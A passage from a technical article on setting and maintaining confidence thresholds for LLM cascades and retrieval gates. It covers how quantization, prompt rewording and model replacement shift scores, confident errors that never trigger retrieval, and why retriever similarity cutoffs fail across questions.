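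With five samples, the entropy can take only a few values. It is 0 when all five agree, 0.72 when one differs and 1.92 when the answers split 2-1-1-1. Suppose the three right examples have entropies of 0, 0 and 1.92. The threshold is then 0.64, and the gate escalates every question with one dissenting sample. If the second example also had one dissenting sample, the threshold would be 0.88 and the gate would keep those questions. Qwen's actual thresholds ranged from 0 on ARC-Easy to 1.343 on HellaSwag, just below the 1.371 of a 3-1-1 split.

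Mudgal reports gains of up to 50 percentage points from escalation, but on tests of 20 to 50 questions. SmolLM2-360M's own accuracy on WinoGrande was 70% in the runs that paired it with one large model and 40% in the runs with another, although the pairing can't affect its answers. That much noise would make differences between thresholds hard to detect. A better threshold would not have helped Gemma 3 1B, because the model gave the same wrong answers so consistently that the gate almost never escalated.

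A tuning rule that accounts for sample size avoids most of this risk by keeping fewer verdicts when examples are scarce. With Badshah and colleagues' rule and 50 examples from MT-Bench, Qwen2.5-7B kept 18.9% of verdicts, of which 5.7% were wrong. With 1,000 examples it kept 24.8%, of which 9.8% were wrong, close to the 10% limit. These are averages over 500 random draws, but an operator has only one sample, which may by chance have unusually few errors. In Salem and colleagues' trials without any shift, thresholds tuned on about 586 examples exceeded the 10% limit up to 11% of the time, although the rule aimed for at most 5%. They attribute this to the small sample, but some of the excess must also come from the test halves, which were equally small and so gave noisy error rates.

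The number of examples of each kind matters as well as the total. In the example with easy and hard questions, a sample of 500 would contain 100 hard ones, and the gate would keep 40 of those answers. If 14 of the 40 were wrong, the 95% interval for the error rate on kept hard answers would run from 22% to 50%. For traffic with half hard questions, the operator's forecast error rate on kept answers would then range from 8% to 17%. *Stopping and Routing LLM Judge Panels* (2026) found that its plans for routing between judges stayed useful under a new mix when the tuning sample held enough examples of the kind that became common. It advises collecting more labels for rare kinds before relying on a route built for them.

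## Thresholds when the model, its precision or its prompt changes

A threshold can also stop fitting when the questions stay the same but the system that scores them changes. An operator may compress the small model to save memory, rewrite its prompt or replace it with a newer model. With a rented model, the provider may do any of these without telling anyone. Operators usually check such changes by measuring benchmark accuracy, but the confidence scores can change a lot while accuracy hardly changes.

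### Why scores move when accuracy doesn't

Consider a question with two answer options. The model computes a raw score for each, called a logit, and its confidence in the better option depends only on the gap γ between the two logits:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−γ))

The larger of the two logits determines the answer, and the gap between them determines the confidence. A gap of 0 gives a confidence of 0.50, and a gap of 2.2 gives 0.90.

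Suppose a change to the model shrinks every gap by a fifth. The answers stay the same, and so do accuracy and AUROC. But a confidence of 0.90 falls to 0.85, and a gate at 0.80 now escalates every answer that used to score between 0.80 and 0.85. The operator would have to lower the threshold to 0.75 to keep accepting the same answers. A change that widened every gap would let more errors through, as the rescaled scores did in the earlier table of ten answers.

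Most changes also move the gaps unevenly. According to *Target-Aware Calibration Data Selection for Preserving Uncertainty in Quantized Language Models* (Yang, Hou and colleagues, 2026), the top two options swap places only if the runner-up's logit gains on the leader's by more than the gap between them. The answer can't change if every logit moves by less than half the gap. The answers at risk are therefore those the model was nearly undecided about. Some go from right to wrong and others from wrong to right, so the net effect on accuracy can be close to zero. A gate at 0.80 adds another boundary, at a gap of 1.39. Scores can cross it in either direction while the answer stays the same, so a benchmark that only counts right answers doesn't detect these crossings.

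Escalating a fixed share of questions still works when a change shifts all the scores evenly, but not when it shifts them unevenly and so reorders them. A live system also receives questions one at a time, so it has to set the cut-off for that share from recent scores. After a sudden change, the cut-off stays wrong until enough new scores have replaced the old ones.

### Quantization

Quantization stores a model's weights in fewer bits, typically 8 or 4 instead of 16. In *One Model, Two Precisions*, Khan and T (2026) tested Qwen3-0.6B, a very small model, at several simulated precisions on 8,398 multiple-choice questions.

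| Precision | Accuracy | Answers that differ |
|---|---|---|
| 16 bits | 49.6% | |
| 8 bits | 49.5% | 5.0% (from the 16-bit copy) |
| 6 bits | 49.8% | 15.8% (from the 8-bit copy) |
| 4 bits | 36.8% | 50.6% (from the 8-bit copy) |

Accuracy stayed within 0.3 points down to 6 bits, but the 6-bit model answered almost one question in six differently from the 8-bit copy. The collapse at 4 bits is probably not typical, because the model is tiny and Khan and T used plain rounding without the error compensation that common methods include.

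In *When Quantization Affects Confidence of Large Language Models?*, Proskurina, Brun and colleagues (2024) measured how confidence changed when they compressed models from four families to 4 bits with GPTQ, a widely used method that fits the rounding to a sample of text. On HellaSwag, confidence in the true answer fell by 0.6 to 3.1 percentage points for models of about 7 billion parameters. The true answer is unknown when a gate runs, so the gate uses confidence in the answer the model gives, which changed by at most 0.3 points.

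Before compression, the models had an average confidence of about 96% but an accuracy of 46% to 61%. When scores are that extreme, confidence in the true answer is nearly the same as accuracy (61.1% and 61.3% for Mistral 7B), so its fall after compression probably reflects lost accuracy more than greater uncertainty. Calibration error rose by 4.1 points for LLaMA 7B on HellaSwag but fell by 3.5 points for OPT 125M on BoolQ, a set of yes/no questions.

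Proskurina and colleagues also found the largest shifts on questions where the full model had been least confident. This follows partly from the formula for p, whose slope is p(1 − p), so the same small change in the gap moves a score of 0.50 about five times as far as a score of 0.95. Scores near a threshold close to 1 therefore shift less than scores near a threshold of 0.6. But if most scores are close to 1, a small shift can still move many answers across the threshold.

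Singh and Sajjad (2025) later compared five models at 16, 8 and 4 bits on five datasets in *Interpreting the Effects of Quantization on LLMs*. Confidence usually fell slightly at 4 bits, and they concluded that quantization did not substantially change confidence or calibration. But Llama 2 7B lost 13% of its confidence on a test of detecting toxic comments and 11% on PIQA, a test of physical common sense, and Mistral 7B lost 10% on HellaSwag.

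On toxic comments, Llama 2's accuracy also fell by 14%, so the lower confidence was at least appropriate. The other two cases are a bigger concern for gating, because Singh and Sajjad don't list them among the large losses of accuracy. Those compressed models would probably have passed a benchmark, but a gate that kept its old threshold would have escalated more questions than planned.

The two studies disagree about Mistral 7B on HellaSwag. In the 2024 study, the model's average confidence in the given answer stayed at 96.9% after compression to 4 bits, while the 2025 study found the 10% fall. The studies used different quantization methods and scored answers differently. Proskurina and colleagues compared the probabilities of whole candidate endings, whereas Singh and Sajjad had the model reply with a single token. The size of the effect seems to depend on the quantization method and the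 scoring format as well as the model, so an operator can't use either study to predict how far the scores in a particular gate will move.

Yang and colleagues ran a broader test, with eight models, nine benchmarks and several 4-bit quantization methods. Depending on the method, accuracy was worse than at full precision in 76% to 85% of the model-benchmark combinations, and ECE was worse in 58% to 67%. These percentages don't show how large the changes were.

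They also tried including questions with narrow gaps between the top two options in the sample text for GPTQ. A sample made up mostly of such questions best preserved decisions about whether a question was answerable, while samples with fewer of them worked better for general multiple-choice questions. An operator who compresses a model for use behind a gate could therefore choose the sample to suit the gate's decision.

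#### Effects by subject

An average over all questions can also hide changes in particular subjects. *Quantisation Reshapes the Metacognitive Geometry of Language Models* (Cacioli, 2026) tested Llama 3 8B on the same 3,000 trivia questions in a 16-bit format and a 5-bit one. It used AUROC and the M-ratio to measure how well the average token probability separated right answers from wrong ones. The M-ratio divides the information in the confidence scores by a measure of the model's skill at the task, so a value of 1 means the scores separate right from wrong answers as well as that skill would predict.

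| Subject | M-ratio, 5 bits | M-ratio, 16 bits | AUROC, 5 bits | AUROC, 16 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arts | 0.606 | 1.542 | 0.710 | 0.680 |
| History | 0.615 | 0.470 | 0.669 | 0.672 |
| Geography | 1.210 | 0.798 | 0.629 | 0.668 |
| Science | 1.352 | 1.436 | 0.619 | 0.643 |

Arts ranked worst by M-ratio at 5 bits and best at 16 bits, while the subjects' order by AUROC was the same in both formats. Cacioli attributes the difference to the M-ratio's division by a skill measure, which changed by different amounts in each subject. Cacioli also warns that the ratio is unstable when that measure is low, as it was for science.

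The stability of the AUROC order is weaker evidence than it looks, because each AUROC has a standard error of about 0.02, with 581 to 956 questions per subject, and history and geography differ by only 0.004 at 16 bits. Cacioli also sampled the answers with some randomness, so two runs in the same format would have differed too. For this model, ranking by subject shows no large change, but an operator who had used the M-ratios to set a separate policy for each subject would have had to reverse some of those policies. Cacioli discovered the problem after using 5-bit results to choose a subject for extra training, then finding no benefit from the training when testing the model at 16 bits.

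#### What compression costs a gate

Salem and colleagues measured how many answers a gate could still keep after compression. For three models on ARC Challenge, they set a new threshold at each precision, with the same 10% limit on errors among kept answers. Average error rates stayed at 7% or lower. But when precision dropped from 16 to 4 bits, the share of answers kept fell from 85% to 76% for Qwen3-4B, from 70% to 62% for Llama 3.1 8B, and from 29% to 6% for Gemma 3 4B, even though Gemma's accuracy fell by less than four points.

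Under Ahuja's cost condition, a cascade that started with Gemma would save money at 16 bits if a Gemma call cost less than 29% of an escalation, but at 4 bits the limit would be 6%. Compression may not make the calls cheap enough to meet the lower limit, because it always saves memory but doesn't always save time. Talukder and Haque (2026), in *When to Assist and What to Suggest*, ran a small gate model on an ordinary processor and found that 4-bit weights cut its size from 4.99 GB to 1.65 GB but made it slightly slower than it was with 32-bit weights.

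Salem and colleagues recommend setting a new threshold whenever the precision changes. They did not test a threshold set at one precision at another, so their results don't show how badly an old one would fail.

Compression mostly affects answers the model is unsure of, so disagreement between two compressed copies might reveal errors. Khan and T tested this by running an 8-bit and a 6-bit copy of the same model on each question. The best measure of disagreement identified errors with an AUROC of 0.684, compared with 0.682 for the entropy of the 8-bit copy alone, so the second copy added almost nothing. Asking the 8-bit copy again with the answer options in a different order worked better, with an AUROC of 0.732, but required a full extra pass.

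### Prompts

Rewording a prompt changes the model's scores even if the question and the weights stay the same, because the model computes its probabilities from the whole input. Salem and colleagues tested this effect with Qwen3-4B on ARC Challenge. They set a threshold under a default prompt, again with a 10% limit on errors among kept answers, and then used it with two other prompts, one that asked the model to reason step by step and one in formal academic wording.

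| Prompt | Threshold | Answers kept | Wrong among kept | Confident errors (all questions) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Default | default | 86.9% | 7.3% | 6.3% |
| Formal | default | 90.0% | 7.8% | 7.0% |
| Reasoning | default | 67.4% | 20.3% | 13.7% |
| Reasoning | new | 36.0% | 6.7% | 2.4% |

Under the formal prompt, the original threshold kept the error rate within the limit, and setting it again made no difference. Under the reasoning prompt, the error rate among kept answers was twice the limit. The gate escalated more questions than before, which would have raised the operator's costs, and it let through more than twice as many confident errors. A new threshold brought the error rate back to 6.7%, but the gate then escalated 64% of questions, compared with 13% under the default prompt.

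Salem and colleagues attribute the failure to reasoning prompts spreading the model's probability over many possible steps, which lowers its confidence even in right answers. Lower confidence explains why the gate kept fewer answers, but not why the error rate among those it kept almost tripled. For that to happen, answers with the same score must have been wrong more often than under the default prompt.

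Rescaling can cause this. Many scores, including the one in this experiment, divide the probability of the chosen option by the total for all the options. Suppose that under the default prompt the model puts 0.72 on "A" and 0.18 on "B", which gives A a score of 0.80. Under a reasoning prompt, most of the probability may go to words that begin an explanation, leaving only 0.004 on "A" and 0.001 on "B". The score is still 0.80, but the two options now hold only 0.5% of the model's probability. The Yes/No score of Xie and colleagues has the same weakness. It is uncertain whether rescaling caused the failure here, and the reasoning prompt may simply have made the model less accurate.

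The experiment covered one model, one benchmark and three prompts, so the result for the formal prompt doesn't mean that changes of style are generally safe. Results can also depend on when a model is asked for its confidence. Cacioli cites an earlier study by the same author in which 12 of 20 frontier models gave inconsistent results when asked before answering and afterwards. Salem and colleagues estimate that a few hundred labelled examples are enough to set a new threshold. That is a modest amount of work for a planned change of prompt, but it is harder to justify for every small edit, which operators may make often.

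### Replacing the model

The typical gaps between a model's logits depend on its size and training, so a new model's scores may fall in a different range even if it is as accurate as the old one. Talukder and Haque measured this for an assistant that listens to a conversation and occasionally offers a short hint. A gate model scores each pause, and the assistant speaks if the score reaches a threshold. The researchers trained six gate models and tested them on 28,058 pauses, of which 12% called for a hint. The table shows each model's F1 score, which combines the share of its hints that were needed with the share of needed hints it gave. It also shows the thresholds that would make the assistant speak at 2% or 10% of the pauses that needed no hint.

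| Gate model | F1 at its own tuned threshold | Threshold for 2% false alarms | Threshold for 10% false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa-large | 0.811 | 0.640 | 0.445 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.800 | 0.680 | 0.360 |
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 0.785 | 0.710 | 0.350 |
| SmolLM2 360M | 0.780 | 0.725 | 0.370 |
| Gemma 3 1B | 0.760 | 0.355 | 0.100 |
| Gemma 3 270M | 0.721 | 0.205 | 0.060 |

For the same false alarm rate, the highest threshold is 3.5 times the lowest. If an operator running Gemma 3 1B at 0.355 upgraded to the more accurate Llama 3.2 1B and kept that threshold, false alarms would rise from 2% to about 10%, or from roughly 500 to 2,500 in this test. The opposite switch would make the assistant miss many of the hints it should give. Gemma 3 270M lost 28 points of F1 at another model's threshold, the worst case Talukder and Haque found.

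Retraining the same model can also change the threshold it needs. To hold false alarms at 2%, RoBERTa-large needed a threshold of 0.640 after one training procedure and 0.815 after another. The better version ranked the pauses best of all the gates but was also the worst calibrated, with an ECE of 0.304, compared with 0.043 for Gemma 3 1B. An operator who chose it for its ranking could not have found the right threshold by treating its scores as probabilities.

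These scores estimate whether a pause needs a hint, not whether an answer is right, so the exact ratios may not apply to a cascade. But entropy-based gates on general language models also need different thresholds. *When Should LLMs Reason?* (Xia, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses entropy to decide whether a model should answer directly or reason step by step. The system lets the model write 64 tokens and adds up the entropy at each one. If the total is above a limit and the entropy is trending upwards, the system prompts the model for a direct answer, because reasoning seems unlikely to settle the question.

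Xia and colleagues searched for a suitable limit for each of seven models. It was 32 for two Llama models and Qwen2.5-7B, 39 for Qwen2.5-32B, 30 for a version of Qwen distilled from DeepSeek-R1, 20 for Qwen3.5-35B and 10 for Qwen3-4B. The three lowest limits belong to models they describe as verbose, likely because stock opening phrases are easy to predict, so the total partly measures a model's writing style. The three models that shared a limit came from two developers, so a threshold can sometimes be kept when a model is replaced, but an operator could not have predicted which models would share one from their names or sizes.

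When the large model in a two-model cascade is replaced, the first gate's threshold remains valid because the small model's scores don't change. Any threshold on the large model's score, however, has to be set again.

### Hosted models that change without notice

An operator who changes a model, its precision or its prompt knows when to set a new threshold. But a hosted model can change in the same ways while keeping the same name. The provider may move it to a lower precision or different serving software, edit the hidden instructions that precede the user's prompt, or update the weights. The operator sees only the answers and, with some services, a few token probabilities.

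Experiments on small models suggest what a change in serving alone might do. Talukder and Haque ran two versions of another gate in several combinations of software and number format and compared the decisions with those of the original on a graphics processor. Agreement ranged from 93.3% to 100% on 60 sampled pauses. The lowest figure means 4 decisions changed, and with so small a sample the true rate of change could be anywhere from about 2% to 16%. Khan and T's 8-bit copy changed 5% of answers with almost no effect on accuracy, so a provider who made that switch could truthfully report that benchmark results were unaffected. Large hosted models may be less sensitive, since Proskurina and colleagues found that compression generally altered larger models less.

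A change to the hidden instructions could matter more. If a provider started asking a model to reason before answering, the effect on a threshold might resemble what Salem and colleagues measured, when the escalation rate and the rate of confident errors both more than doubled.

Some providers offer dated versions of a model, and using one avoids at least the updates to the weights. Without a dated version, the escalation rate is the easiest thing to monitor, but it also responds to changes in traffic. An operator can distinguish model changes from traffic changes by sending the model the same set of questions at regular intervals. Any change in the confidence scores on those questions beyond the usual variation between runs must come from the model or the way the provider serves it.

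## Confident errors that never trigger retrieval

A retrieval gate makes a system search for documents only when the model's confidence score for its answer from memory falls below a threshold. An operator can reset a threshold that no longer fits, but no usable threshold will catch a wrong answer that scores as high as the right ones.

As in the Sinclair Lewis example, the system returns the answer from memory if its confidence score reaches the threshold, and otherwise fetches documents and has the model answer again. Most versions return this second answer, but Xie and colleagues return whichever answer scores higher. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) lists several alternatives to scoring the finished answer. DRAGIN combines token uncertainty with the model's attention patterns, SeaKR reads the model's internal states, and Self-RAG trains the model to write special tokens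 that request a search. An older rule is to search when the question is about an obscure person or thing, because models know less about those. This rule doesn't depend on confidence, but it would skip the search when the model is wrong about a famous person.

### Four outcomes and what the log records

The memory answer can be right or wrong, and the gate can search or not. Xie and colleagues published enough detail to count the four outcomes for Qwen3 4B on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions. They sorted the model's answers into ten equal groups by score. The three lowest groups had average scores of 0.000, 0.001 and 0.234, and the other seven averaged 0.977 or more. A threshold a little below 0.9 sends roughly the three lowest groups to the retriever. Out of 1,000 questions:

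| Memory answer | Gate | Questions | What the log contains |
|---|---|---|---|
| right | no search | 481 | one answer, high score |
| wrong | no search | 219 | one answer, high score |
| right | search | 61 | two answers, low first score, documents |
| wrong | search | 239 | two answers, low first score, documents |

The gate misses 219 of the model's 458 errors, or 48%, and these make up 31% of the answers it returns without searching. Their log entries look the same as those of the 481 right answers. After a search, an operator can compare the answers from before and after it and check the second against the documents, but a skipped search leaves nothing to compare. The search rate doesn't reveal the problem either, since overconfidence only lowers it. Operators can find these errors only by checking the answers or running the search anyway.

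Scores based on repeated sampling also miss confident errors. In *When Confidence Takes the Wrong Path* (2026), five samples showed no disagreement on 42% of the errors from a system that searched a knowledge graph and 59% of the errors from one that searched by text similarity. With twenty samples, 68% of the second system's errors on one set of multi-step questions still showed no disagreement. Both systems had already fetched documents, so the share could be different for answers from memory.

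### The TriviaQA experiment

Xie and colleagues compared the gate with never searching and always searching, using Qwen3 4B as released and after supervised fine-tuning. The table adds their reported gains to each model's accuracy without retrieval.

| Policy | Released model: searches | Released model: accuracy | Fine-tuned model: searches | Fine-tuned model: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never search | 0% | 54.2% | 0% | 52.5% |
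| Threshold 0.01 | 21.5% | 62.1% | not reported | not reported |
| Threshold 0.1 | 25.0% | 63.3% | 1.6% | 53.3% |
| Threshold 0.2 | not reported | not reported | 19.4% | 60.8% |
| Threshold 0.7 | 29.0% | 64.5% | 57.6% | 71.3% |
| Threshold 0.9 | 30.6% | 64.8% | 83.5% | 72.2% |
| Always search | 100% | 72.7% | 100% | 72.3% |

(For the released model, the reported gain from always searching is 17.8 points, slightly less than the 18.5 that the two accuracies imply.)

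At a threshold of 0.9, the released model's gate achieved about 60% of the accuracy gain from constant retrieval with 31% of the searches. It was still 7 to 8 points less accurate than constant retrieval, and raising the threshold from 0.1 to 0.9 recovered only 1.5 points because few scores lay between those values.

The fine-tuned model came within a point of constant retrieval while searching on 58% of questions. Its ranking improved (AUROC rose from 0.829 to 0.908), but most of the gain came from searching more. If both models had searched on the lowest-scoring 30% of their answers, the released model would have left 219 confident errors per 1,000 questions and the fine-tuned one 204. At 60%, they would have left 59 and 35. An operator who can't fine-tune a model could therefore remove most of its confident errors by searching on a larger, fixed share of questions, as long as the scores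 near 1 aren't tied.

### Gating on stated confidence

Operators of commercial models often have access only to the model's stated confidence. In *Beyond Self-Knowledge*, Sah, Zhang and Lian (2026) tested a retrieval gate based on stated confidence in July 2026, using three models that a gateway service listed as GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 5. Each model gave an answer and a confidence between 0 and 1. If the confidence was below a threshold, a keyword-based retriever fetched up to five passages and the model answered again. The researchers chose each model's threshold on separate questions and tested it on 500 questions from each of six datasets. They scored answers by F1, here a measure of word overlap with the reference answer.

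The best threshold for GPT-5.5 and Gemini was 1.0, so the gate skipped the search only when the model reported complete certainty. GPT-5.5 searched on 98.5% of questions and Gemini on 62.8%, another case where the same confidence score meant different things for different models. Claude's best threshold was 0.9, and it searched on 75.9% of questions.

On Natural Questions, a set of real search queries, Gemini reported a confidence of 1.0 for 55% of the questions. Using the confidence gate gave an F1 of 0.368, compared with 0.415 for always retrieving. A stricter threshold couldn't have helped, because 1.0 is the top of the scale.

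Averaged over all models and datasets, F1 was 0.483 with the gate, 0.467 with constant retrieval and 0.401 with no retrieval. Only 3 of the 18 comparisons between the gate and constant retrieval were statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. Two favoured the gate, and the third, Gemini on Natural Questions, favoured constant retrieval.

GPT-5.5's gain of 0.034 on Natural Questions, one of the two wins, can't be due mainly to the gate, which searched on 98.8% of questions. Skipping the other 1.2% can't change the average F1 by more than 0.012. The rest of the gain must come from other differences between the two set-ups, such as the prompts or randomness in the answers. Across the six datasets, GPT-5.5 gained 0.016 on average, the same as the average for all three models, although it almost always searched. The overall advantage is therefore weak evidence for selective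 retrieval.

Sah and colleagues also compared the gate with searching on the same number of randomly chosen questions. The gate did better in 17 of 18 cases, by 0.024 on average, but the random policy reused answers from the two fixed policies, so this comparison has the same problem. In a cleaner test, low stated confidence was only slightly better than chance at predicting which questions retrieval would improve (AUROC 0.628). The gate used 20% fewer passages than constant retrieval but 28% more tokens, because the model first answered every question from memory.

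### Which wrong beliefs score high

Models tend to be less confident when they lack an answer than when they have a wrong one. *Beyond Calibration* (2026) sorted models' failures into types and found that hallucinated answers had the highest average confidence, 0.837 before reasoning and 0.758 after it. When a model lacked the knowledge, it often started out uncertain and became less confident after answering. A confidence gate should therefore trigger retrieval more reliably for missing knowledge than for false beliefs.

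**Outdated facts** were right when the model learned them. Elbadry, Heakl and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Forgetting*, asked six open models about positions that change hands, such as heads of government and football coaches. Llama 2, for example, named Thomas Tuchel as the coach of Paris Saint-Germain in 2026, when the coach was Luis Enrique. A gate that flagged answers above the 80th percentile of entropy missed 55% of these outdated answers on average, from 37% for Llama 3.1 to 72% for Qwen2.5. About 31% of the outdated answers had lower entropy than the typical right answer.

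Elbadry and colleagues conclude that confidence scores are inherently unable to detect outdated facts, because the scores detected whether a fact had changed with an AUROC of only 0.49 to 0.57. But a gate has to detect wrong answers rather than changed facts, and outdated answers had higher average entropy than right answers about unchanged facts (1.99 against 1.12), so the gate catches some of them. A probe trained to recognise changed facts reached an average AUROC of 0.89, but it requires the model's weights and labelled examples. The models had 2 to 9 billion parameters and training data ending between 2022 and 2024, so newer ones may behave differently.

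New events are easier for a retrieval gate to handle than changes to old facts. In *TiEBe* (2025), a test of recall of world events, most models refused to answer questions about events from 2023 to 2025, around or after the end of their training data, much more often than questions about earlier events. When a team has changed coaches, a refusal is less likely to warn the gate, because the model already has a plausible name to give.

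An operator could instead search whenever the answer might have changed since the model's training ended. The operator would need to know that date, and asking the model for it is unreliable. *LLMLagBench* (2025) reports that models may give a cutoff that is too early and also invent events from well after their training.

Popular misconceptions are hard to catch because the model learned them from people who believed them. *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) measured semantic entropy on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that people often get wrong. Wrong answers had slightly higher entropy on average, but the AUROC was only 0.58. Probes of the models' internal activations reached 0.77 to 0.92, so those activations contained some information about correctness that the sampled answers didn't show.

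**Confused names** have the thinnest evidence. When the models tested by Elbadry and colleagues named someone who had never held the position, entropy was higher (2.93) than for outdated answers, so a gate would catch more of these errors. But some mix-ups recur when a model is asked again. In *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models*, Meyer, Rossi and colleagues (2026) asked DeepSeek Flash and Claude Sonnet 5 the same 99 trivia questions and drew three extra answers to each. All three extra answers repeated the original mistake in four of DeepSeek's nine errors and two of Claude's eight. One of these repeated mistakes attributed a fact to the wrong boxer.

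Stated confidence did much better on the same questions, with AUROCs of 0.956 and 0.937 compared with 0.765 and 0.790 for agreement between samples. These figures are imprecise because there were so few errors, but they suggest that a mistake repeated in every sample can still come with lower stated confidence.

Models can also answer incorrectly when they know the right answer, and *Trust Me, I'm Wrong* (2025) found that a significant share of these errors occurred at high certainty. Checking in advance whether a model knows a fact therefore doesn't guarantee that it will answer correctly when a user asks.

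### When constant retrieval is the better policy

Constant retrieval avoids the problem of confident errors that skip the search, but it can also replace right answers with wrong ones. Dong, Qin and Shah (2026), in *Know Before You Fetch*, show how much a gate could gain from avoiding this. A perfect gate is right whenever either the memory answer or the answer with documents is right. Its accuracy is therefore the accuracy from memory plus the share of questions that retrieval rescues, which equals the accuracy of constant retrieval plus the share that it harms. So the most a gate can add to the better of the two fixed policies is

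min(rescue rate, harm rate)

If retrieval rarely makes answers worse, always searching is nearly as good as a perfect gate. Dong and colleagues tested this on about 2,000 TriviaQA questions with two sources of documents, a small pool for each question that usually contained the answer and an index of 3.5 million Wikipedia passages. The gate retrieved zero, one or five passages. The last two columns show its gain in accuracy over the best policy that ignored confidence, first with at most two passages per question on average and then with the same running time.

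| Model and source | From memory | With five passages | Rescued | Harmed | Gain, same passage limit | Gain, same time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, pools | 54.1% | 84.1% | 33.7% | 3.7% | +1.1 | −3.0 |
| Qwen3-8B, Wikipedia | 54.1% | 55.5% | 14.7% | 13.2% | +5.1 | +4.4 |
| Qwen3-32B, Wikipedia | 68.2% | 61.6% | 9.2% | 15.8% | +1.0 | +1.0 |

With the pools, the gate could hardly improve on always retrieving, and giving every question two or three passages did better than the gate at the same passage limit. On Wikipedia, retrieval often harmed answers the model had got right, so choosing when to search was worthwhile. For Qwen3-32B, even never searching was better than always searching.

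Gating takes extra time, which weakens the case for it, because the model has to answer from memory before the gate can decide. With the pools, answering from memory took 107 milliseconds, compared with 146 for retrieving one passage and answering with it. A gate that chooses between no passage and one therefore saves time only if it skips the search on more than 107/146, or 73%, of questions. If the alternative is five passages, which took 276 milliseconds, the gate has to skip more than 39%. The selected gate skipped only 19%.

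A gate is more useful when the operator can't run a search for every question. With a limit of half a passage per question, it beat random choice by 1.0 to 7.5 points in all seven settings that Dong and colleagues tested. But once they counted the time spent answering from memory, the advantage remained in only three settings, all on Wikipedia.

Constant retrieval clearly won on medical questions. *Confidence-Based Adaptive Retrieval Fails Where It Matters Most* (She, Deng and colleagues, 2026) tested Qwen2.5-32B on three sets of 500 questions. On medical licensing questions, confidence had an AUROC of 0.781, but retrieval added only 2.4 points. On MedXpertQA, a set of specialist questions, retrieval raised accuracy from 14.8% to 26.0%, but the AUROC was 0.506, and the best threshold was one that always triggered a search. Two other tables in the paper give AUROCs of 0.45 and 0.39 for the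 same score, so the exact value is uncertain, but none of the three would make confidence useful for deciding when to search.

Better confidence estimates would not have changed the decision much, because the model gets 85% of its answers wrong and few searches are worth skipping. Retrieval corrected 66 of the 500 specialist answers and harmed 13, so a perfect gate could have improved on always retrieving by at most 2.6 points.

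She and colleagues also tested the stated confidence of five newer models on 200 questions per set. On MedXpertQA, the AUROC of that confidence ranged from 0.408 for DeepSeek-V4-Pro to 0.614 for Qwen3.7-Plus, even though the models' accuracies were 31% to 58%. DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Kimi-K2.6 were also close to chance on the licensing questions, so the difficulty of specialist questions can't fully explain the weak signal. She and colleagues recommend always retrieving in medicine unless an operator has checked the model's confidence on the kind of question it will receive.

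Other results are more favourable to gating. *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly* (2026) trained a model to state its confidence and used that confidence to trigger retrieval on five question sets. The model outperformed DRAGIN and FLARE, another method based on token uncertainty, while searching far less often. Without the training, the same model did poorly. In *Decide Then Retrieve* (2026), setting the gate to search less often reduced accuracy only slightly.

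An operator can have the system always search when a question's answer changes over time, as with office holders, prices or medical guidance, and use the gate only for other questions. This rule would have covered the outdated coach example whatever the model's confidence, if the documents were current.

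## Retriever and reranker scores used as gates

After a search, the system uses a different set of scores to decide which documents enter the prompt, and sometimes whether to answer. These scores measure how well each document matches the question. The usual training methods don't make a score of 0.7 mean a 70% chance that the document is relevant, though an operator might read it that way.

### How the scores arise

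Most retrievers turn the question and each document into separate embedding vectors. The similarity score is the dot product of the two vectors or their cosine, which ignores their lengths. Developers usually train these retrievers with a contrastive loss, which compares the score of the right passage, s⁺, with those of wrong passages for the same question:

loss = −log( e^(s⁺/τ) / Σ e^(s/τ) )

The sum runs over all the passages, and the constant τ sets how strongly score differences affect the loss. Suppose τ is 0.05, the right passage scores 0.62 and two wrong ones score 0.50 and 0.48. The fraction inside the logarithm is 0.87. If all three scores rise by 0.2, the fraction stays the same, because the top and bottom are multiplied by the same factor. The loss therefore depends on the differences between the scores, and their overall level can vary between questions.

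Ranking tests can't detect a constant shift in scores either. *Regime-Conditional Retrieval* (Bacellar, 2026) approximates the chance that the right passage outscores another candidate as Φ(S/σ), where S is the right passage's score minus the candidates' average, σ is the standard deviation of the candidates' scores, and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Adding a constant to every score changes neither S nor σ, so the estimate stays the same. The formula fitted well (R² of at least 0.90) for six of eight combinations of question type and embedding model.

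A reranker instead reads the question and the document together. One common type works like the Yes/No score of Xie and colleagues, dividing the probability of the word "true" by the combined probability of "true" and "false". This score looks like a probability of relevance, but its level also depends on training. In *RE-RAG*, Kim and Lee (2024) trained a reranker of this type, which they call a relevance estimator, without relevance labels. For each question, they measured how likely a generator was to produce the right answer from each passage, converted these likelihoods into shares that sum to one, and trained the estimator to match them.

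Their training loss has three terms, and adding the same constant to the estimator's log-odds for every passage of a question changes none of them. Passages that contained the answer scored an average of 0.435 on Natural Questions and 0.561 on TriviaQA, with a separate estimator for each dataset. Without the division by the sum, both averages fell below 0.001, so the scores could still rank passages, but a threshold on them would have been useless.

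### One cutoff for different questions

Two invented searches show how this affects a cutoff of 0.7. One user asks the earlier question about the 1930 Nobel Prize in Literature. The retriever scores the page on Sinclair Lewis at 0.62, the page on Upton Sinclair at 0.50 and a page on the Peace Prize at 0.48. Another user asks who won the literature prize in 1940. Nobody did, but no page in the collection mentions this, and the pages on the winners of 1938, 1939 and 1944 score 0.79, 0.81 and 0.80.

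The cutoff drops the right page for the 1930 question and admits three useless pages for the 1940 question. Lowering it to 0.6 admits the Lewis page but still admits the three useless ones, and raising it to 0.85 drops everything. No cutoff works for both questions, even though the retriever ranked the 1930 candidates perfectly.

Kim and Lee's results show the same problem between datasets. They used two retrievers trained by the same method, one on Natural Questions and one on TriviaQA, and made the system decline to answer when the similarity scores of its 25 passages were too low. Without a cutoff, the system was right on 61.5% of answerable questions from Natural Questions and 80.4% of those from TriviaQA, where "answerable" means that at least one passage contained the answer.

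| Cosine cutoff | Natural Questions: accuracy on answerable | Natural Questions: unanswerable declined | TriviaQA: accuracy on answerable | TriviaQA: unanswerable declined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 61.3% | 2.3% | 77.3% | 14.3% |
| 0.6 | 56.2% | 27.8% | 51.6% | 62.7% |
| 0.7 | 34.9% | 71.3% | 9.2% | 94.7% |
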